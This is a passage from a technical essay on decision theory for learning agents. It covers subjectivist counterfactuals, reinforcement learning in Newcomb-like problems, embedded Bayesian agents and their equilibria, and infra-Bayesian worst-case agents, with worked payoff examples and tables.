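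In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that people have looked too hard for a correct procedure. On his *subjectivist* view, counterfactual beliefs are like probabilities, in that a few coherence rules exclude the irrational ones but permit a wide range of others. An agent at the bridge may then expect crossing to go well even supposing it has proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The proof of T fails for such an agent, because it no longer follows that the agent would cross only for a bad reason. Because the agent is disposed to ignore such a proof, no such proof exists, and the agent never actually has to ignore one.

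This freedom also allows mistakes. An agent that discounts a proof of disaster on the troll's bridge should still heed a proof that the planks are rotten, but coherence alone doesn't distinguish the two proofs. Coherence also doesn't obviously forbid an agent to believe that taking $10 would yield nothing. An agent that acts on that belief will never take the $10, so it will never learn that the belief is false.

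Commenters on *On decision-prediction fixed points* disagree about whether an agent that is certain of its act can consider alternatives. One points out that he can know exactly what a tic-tac-toe program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move. The post's author answers that a reasoner who knew all the logical facts would be supposing a contradiction.

The tic-tac-toe player can avoid the contradiction by imagining a different mark on the board while leaving the program unchanged. The rules of the game then determine what happens next. The same method solves the five-and-ten problem, because the payoff is whatever sum we imagine the agent taking. The method is not enough when a twin, a predictor or a troll also depends on the program, since we must then decide whether they change along with the act. A causalist holds them fixed, while a follower of FDT changes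 everything that computes the same function. Both accept that two copies of a deterministic program cannot act differently. They disagree about whether an agent should respect that fact when it imagines an act it will not perform, and no proof about the programs can settle that disagreement.

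## Learning one's own influence on a world that responds

An agent that cannot prove what an untried act would lead to may be able to find out by trying it. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts repeatedly, receives a numerical reward each time, and adjusts its policy to increase its reward. It needs no theory of causes or evidence to do this, but whether it learns to take one box or two depends on what it records.

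### Rewards that depend on the policy

Most theory of reinforcement learning assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which only the current state and the agent's act affect the next state and the reward, apart from chance. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, extended this model to the *Newcomb-like decision process*, which consists of:

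- a finite set of states and a finite set of acts;
- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the probabilities of the next state;
- a bounded reward function R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The new element is π, the agent's policy, which appears in both functions. The world can therefore respond to how likely the agent was to take an action, whatever it actually does.

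Bell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that experiments by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks well worth the extra minutes. But if every car of this type always drove carefully, people would learn that they could safely cut in front of these cars, and journeys would take longer than the experiment suggested.

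In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. On average, one-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5, while the policy as a whole is worth 5 + 5p.

### Why learning leads to ratifiable policies

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each act. When act a brings reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

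Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If there are several states, it keeps a separate estimate for each act in each state and adds the discounted value of the state that follows. It mostly takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally explores another.

Suppose such an agent starts out one-boxing 80% of the time. The opaque box is full in 80% of rounds, so one-boxing averages 8 and two-boxing 13. The agent therefore takes both boxes more often, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and two-boxing still pays 5 more. The agent's average earnings eventually fall from 9 a round to 5, although it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

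Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the agent keeps visiting, provided that two conditions hold. The agent must be *greedy in the limit*, meaning that the probability of its taking an act whose estimate is at or arbitrarily close to the highest tends to 1. Its estimates must also become accurate if its policy converges. Standard learning methods meet the second condition if the agent never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the world's response is continuous in the policy. If the limit were not ratifiable in one of these states, some act that the agent kept taking there would be worse than another, given how the world responds to the limit policy. The agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would drop the worse act, so its policy would not have converged.

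The loss can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of their examples, the reward for the first of two acts is always 1 higher than the reward for the second, but both rewards fall by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of the first act. The best policy is p = 0.505, which is worth about 0.50. The only ratifiable policy is to always take the first act, which is worth −24.

An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the acts it keeps taking are equally good given its policy. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so the agent could settle on one-boxing, but only if it had not learned that two-boxing would pay more. The policy p = 0.505 fails even this weaker condition, because it mixes two acts of unequal value.

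These results depend on a predictor that responds to the policy. If it instead foresaw the act itself with 90% accuracy, even when the agent tossed a coin, one-boxing would average 9 and two-boxing 6, so the same learner would take one box. In both cases the learner records the average reward that follows each act. When the predictor foresees the act, the act is evidence about the prediction, and the averages include this evidence, as in EDT. When the predictor knows only the policy, the act is no further evidence about the box, so the averages reflect only the act's effect.

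A learner could also record its average payoff for each policy. If it one-boxed for a thousand rounds and then two-boxed for a thousand, with the predictor following each change, it would record averages of 10 and 5 and then choose one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind come to follow whichever policy in a given set has the highest evidential expected utility. But there are far more policies than acts, and they say it remains to be seen how practical it is to learn a policy's value directly.

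### Learning that never settles

A ratifiable policy always exists if the world's response is continuous, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus with no travelling cost, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the act that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise. As ε shrinks towards 0, the agent never mixes evenly between the cities, so it cannot converge.

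A *softmax* agent can mix. It chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where the *temperature* β falls over time, so that ever smaller differences between the estimates matter. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to defeat it. There are three acts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the expected reward of act i is

pᵢ₊₁ + 4 · 13³ · pᵢ · (p₁ − ¼)(p₂ − ¼)(p₃ − ¼).

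The second term applies only while all three probabilities are at least ¼, and act 1 counts as the act after act 3.

| Probabilities of acts 1, 2 and 3 | Reward for act 1 | Reward for act 2 | Reward for act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 2.05 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. Near it, whichever act the agent takes slightly more often has the highest reward, so the agent moves away from the mixture. Further out, act 3 has the highest reward when act 1 is common, act 2 when act 3 is common, and act 1 when act 2 is common, so the agent keeps shifting from act 1 to act 3 to act 2 and back to act 1. With probability 1, the policy of a softmax agent whose temperature falls to 0 never converges.

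Softmax agents converged in many of the problems that Bell and colleagues simulated, if the temperature fell slowly enough. In one version of Death in Damascus, the reward is 0 for meeting Death in Damascus, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo, and 10 for escaping him in either city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability ⅔. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling speeds, and the agent reliably learned this policy when cooling was slow.

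They obtained a different result in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10, a win scores 1, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. They conjecture that slow-cooling softmax agents never converge in this game. In five runs, ε-greedy agents that explored 1% of the time switched from one sign to another in longer and longer cycles. This does them little harm, because an agent that plays one sign 99% of the time nearly always draws and loses only about 0.09 a round. The only ratifiable policy, playing each sign a third of the time, is the worst possible policy and loses an average of 3 a round.

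The share of time an agent spends on each act may converge even when its policy doesn't. Bell and colleagues prove that, for ε-greedy agents in problems with one state, all acts with a positive long-run share must be equally good when the agent is certain to take them. In the uneven Damascus problem, always going earns 5 and always staying earns 0, so the share of time such an agent spends in each city can't converge to the proportions of the best policy.

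### An agent that predicts its own acts

The value learner has no model of itself, so it cannot ask what its act suggests about its own policy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an idealised agent that can. Its hypotheses are *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own acts as well as for everything it observes. If w(λ) is the prior weight of universe λ, the agent's probability for a history h is

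ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) · λ(h), summed over the universes λ.

When the agent considers act a after history h, it reweights the universes by how strongly each predicted that act:

w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h).

The agent then uses the new weights to predict what it will observe next. An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximises expected reward under these predictions. Meulemans and colleagues call the usual kind of agent *decoupled*. Such an agent has hypotheses only about the environment and does not treat its own acts as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

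In one of their examples, two such agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The agents are identical, but neither knows it. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and assumes that if it is not a copy, its policy is an independent draw from the same prior. If an agent's current credence that the other is a copy is c, cooperating is worth 2c − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates once c is above ½.

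If α is below ½, both start by defecting. But each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Suppose an unrelated player would defect k times in a row with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ. With α = 0.2, the agents defect for three rounds and then cooperate for ever. If α is at most 1/11, they defect for ever, because the chance that the other is an unrelated player who always defects stays high enough to make defecting the better choice. What they learn about the link between their choices therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

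### Embedded equilibria

To describe how such agents end up behaving, Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*:

- each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs;
- each agent's probabilities for its own history, including its acts, match the true ones.

In the ε version, the probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to ε for any event. The exact version needs an extra rule, because an agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of 0, which leaves probabilities conditional on defection undefined. The rule defines them as the limit of beliefs that give every act a small positive probability. If these beliefs allow only matching choices, each twin expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

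An *embedded equilibrium* replaces agents' private beliefs about untaken acts with shared ones. All agents know one another's policies and share a probability distribution q over the universes that their similarities allow. An agent evaluates acts it sometimes takes using the true probabilities and acts it never takes using q. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is best by this calculation and the actual universe is among those allowed. If q holds the other players' policies fixed, every Nash equilibrium qualifies. In the one-round twins' dilemma, mutual cooperation qualifies only if q links the twins' choices, so the definition turns the dispute between CDT and EDT into a question about q without settling it.

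The convergence theorem covers games repeated for ever, in which every agent sees all past acts and knows its own rewards. Each agent must give every possible history some probability and play an embedded best response. Its beliefs must also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that for some constant C above 0,

ρ(h) ≥ C × (the true probability of h), for every history h.

An agent meets this condition if it gives some weight to the true universe. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' continuing policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents all started with the same beliefs, their behaviour also becomes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

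### The grain of truth as a fixed point

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's hypotheses, and so on. The set of hypotheses therefore has to be a fixed point that already includes the agents who reason with it.

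AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent from 2000, cannot represent a world that contains AIXI itself. It gives some weight to every environment that a program can simulate in a certain approximate sense, but AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in any of them. Meulemans and colleagues credit Jan Leike and co-authors (2016) and Cole Wyeth and co-authors (2025) with solving this problem for decoupled agents by using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The 2025 work also covers Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own policy but keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to agents with joint beliefs about their own policy and the environment.

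An agent that predicts its actions and observations jointly also needs hypotheses that include its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that predicts both with a single mixture but lacks such hypotheses, and found that it fails to learn some sequences.

Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative to the reflective oracle. Their *reflective universal inductor* answers questions about the predictions of one mixture, an average over programs that may consult those same predictions. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, but it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan. These constructions prove that suitable hypotheses exist, but no computer could run either agent exactly.

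### The case for treating acts as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues could have used the same universes with CDT by leaving the weights unchanged when the agent considers an act. They give two reasons for following EDT instead. EDT allows cooperation in ways that CDT does not, and it uses conditional probabilities, which current AI prediction models already estimate, but these models do not easily represent outside interventions on an act.

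They add that similar agents are common, because AI systems may share a base model, organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution. A prior that favours simple universes accounts for this similarity, since a routine shared by several agents needs describing only once. They prove that an agent whose prior links its own policy to its environment predicts at least as well, on average over that prior, as an agent with the same prior but without the links.

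This is a good reason for an agent to learn about others from its own acts, but a weaker reason to choose acts for what they would reveal. A causal decision theorist could update her beliefs about others after each act and still hold those beliefs fixed while comparing her options. She would then predict others well but still defect against her twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

Experience may not show the agent which account of its influence is right. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that gives credence α to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. This agent comes to cooperate above the same threshold for α as the embedded agent, but it believes that its cooperation *causes* the other's. The agent could tell the two hypotheses apart if the players ever chose differently, but deterministic copies never do. In general environments, where an act may also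 affect what the agent observes next, decoupled and embedded agents have mathematically the same subjective equilibria.

The more serious objection is that in such environments, where the agent also has to learn its rewards, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent that expects disaster from every other act never tries one, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its expectation. Decoupled Bayesian agents have this problem too, and it resembles the one that kept a robot following FixDT from learning to use its motor. Convergence guarantees accurate predictions about the acts the agent takes, but its beliefs about other acts still depend largely on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues therefore call for more active exploration, which they leave to future work.

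### Preparing for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is another response to a world too complex to model. It does not require the agent's hypotheses to include the truth. It distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, which the agent averages over, from *Knightian* uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities. For Knightian uncertainty, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a set of hypotheses, which is the rule suggested for the buyer of the two $1 boxes.

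After an observation, the agent still counts the value of the possibilities it has ruled out. Suppose the probability of Heads is 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under another, and Tails would have been worth 10. If the coin lands Heads and the agent can now earn r, its position is worth 0.8r + 2 under the first hypothesis and 0.2r + 8 under the second, before a rescaling that doesn't affect its choice. The worst-case hypothesis is therefore the same as before the toss, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

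Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version for problems with a single state. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy R reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing, and predicts one-boxing with probability (2R − 1)p + (1 − R). The policy is then worth

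11 − 10R + (20R − 11)p.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes | Each half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy, which switches from taking both boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy rises above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues conclude that the agent makes this choice for the correct reason, whereas EDT takes one box without modelling the causes properly.

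The experiment shows less than this suggests, because the agent knows the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the prediction rule from the start. It has nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It takes one box because it compares whole policies and lets the prediction vary with them. Any agent that maximised ex ante value would do the same.

The worst-case rule would matter if the agent knew only that the accuracy was between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing could be worth as little as 5 and two-boxing as little as 1, while choosing each half the time is worth 5.5 at any accuracy. The infra-Bayesian agent would therefore toss a coin, even if the predictor was perfect and one-boxing would have earned 10. An agent that spread its credence evenly over the range would use the average accuracy of 0.75 and take one box.

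Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses through this caution in a problem without a predictor. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In "risky" worlds, choosing the better arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with someone who knew the true world. The table gives results for agents that always take the act that looks best.

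| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the harm from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

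### What each agent holds fixed

We can compare the three agents in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. Suppose an agent has taken one box in every round so far, earning 10 each time, and now considers taking both.

| Agent | What it holds fixed | What it expects from taking both |
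|---|---|---|
| Value learner, once its estimates are accurate | Its policy, and so the prediction | 15 |
| Embedded Bayesian | Its history and its prior over universes | Between 5 and 15 |
| Infra-Bayesian that knows the rule | The rule linking policy to prediction | 5, as a policy |

The embedded agent's choice depends on how it would explain taking both boxes. If it would attribute the act to a random slip from its habit of one-boxing, it expects the opaque box to be full. If it would conclude that its policy in this round was to take both, it expects the box to be empty, because the predictor knew the policy. With a credence of s in the slip, taking both is worth 15s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 10s, so the agent takes one box only if s is below ½. It cannot learn what s should be from its history, since it has never taken both.

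The agent could take both boxes once to find out, but the result would depend on why it took both. The box would almost certainly be full if a rare random slip made the agent take both, but empty if the agent had changed its policy and the predictor knew.
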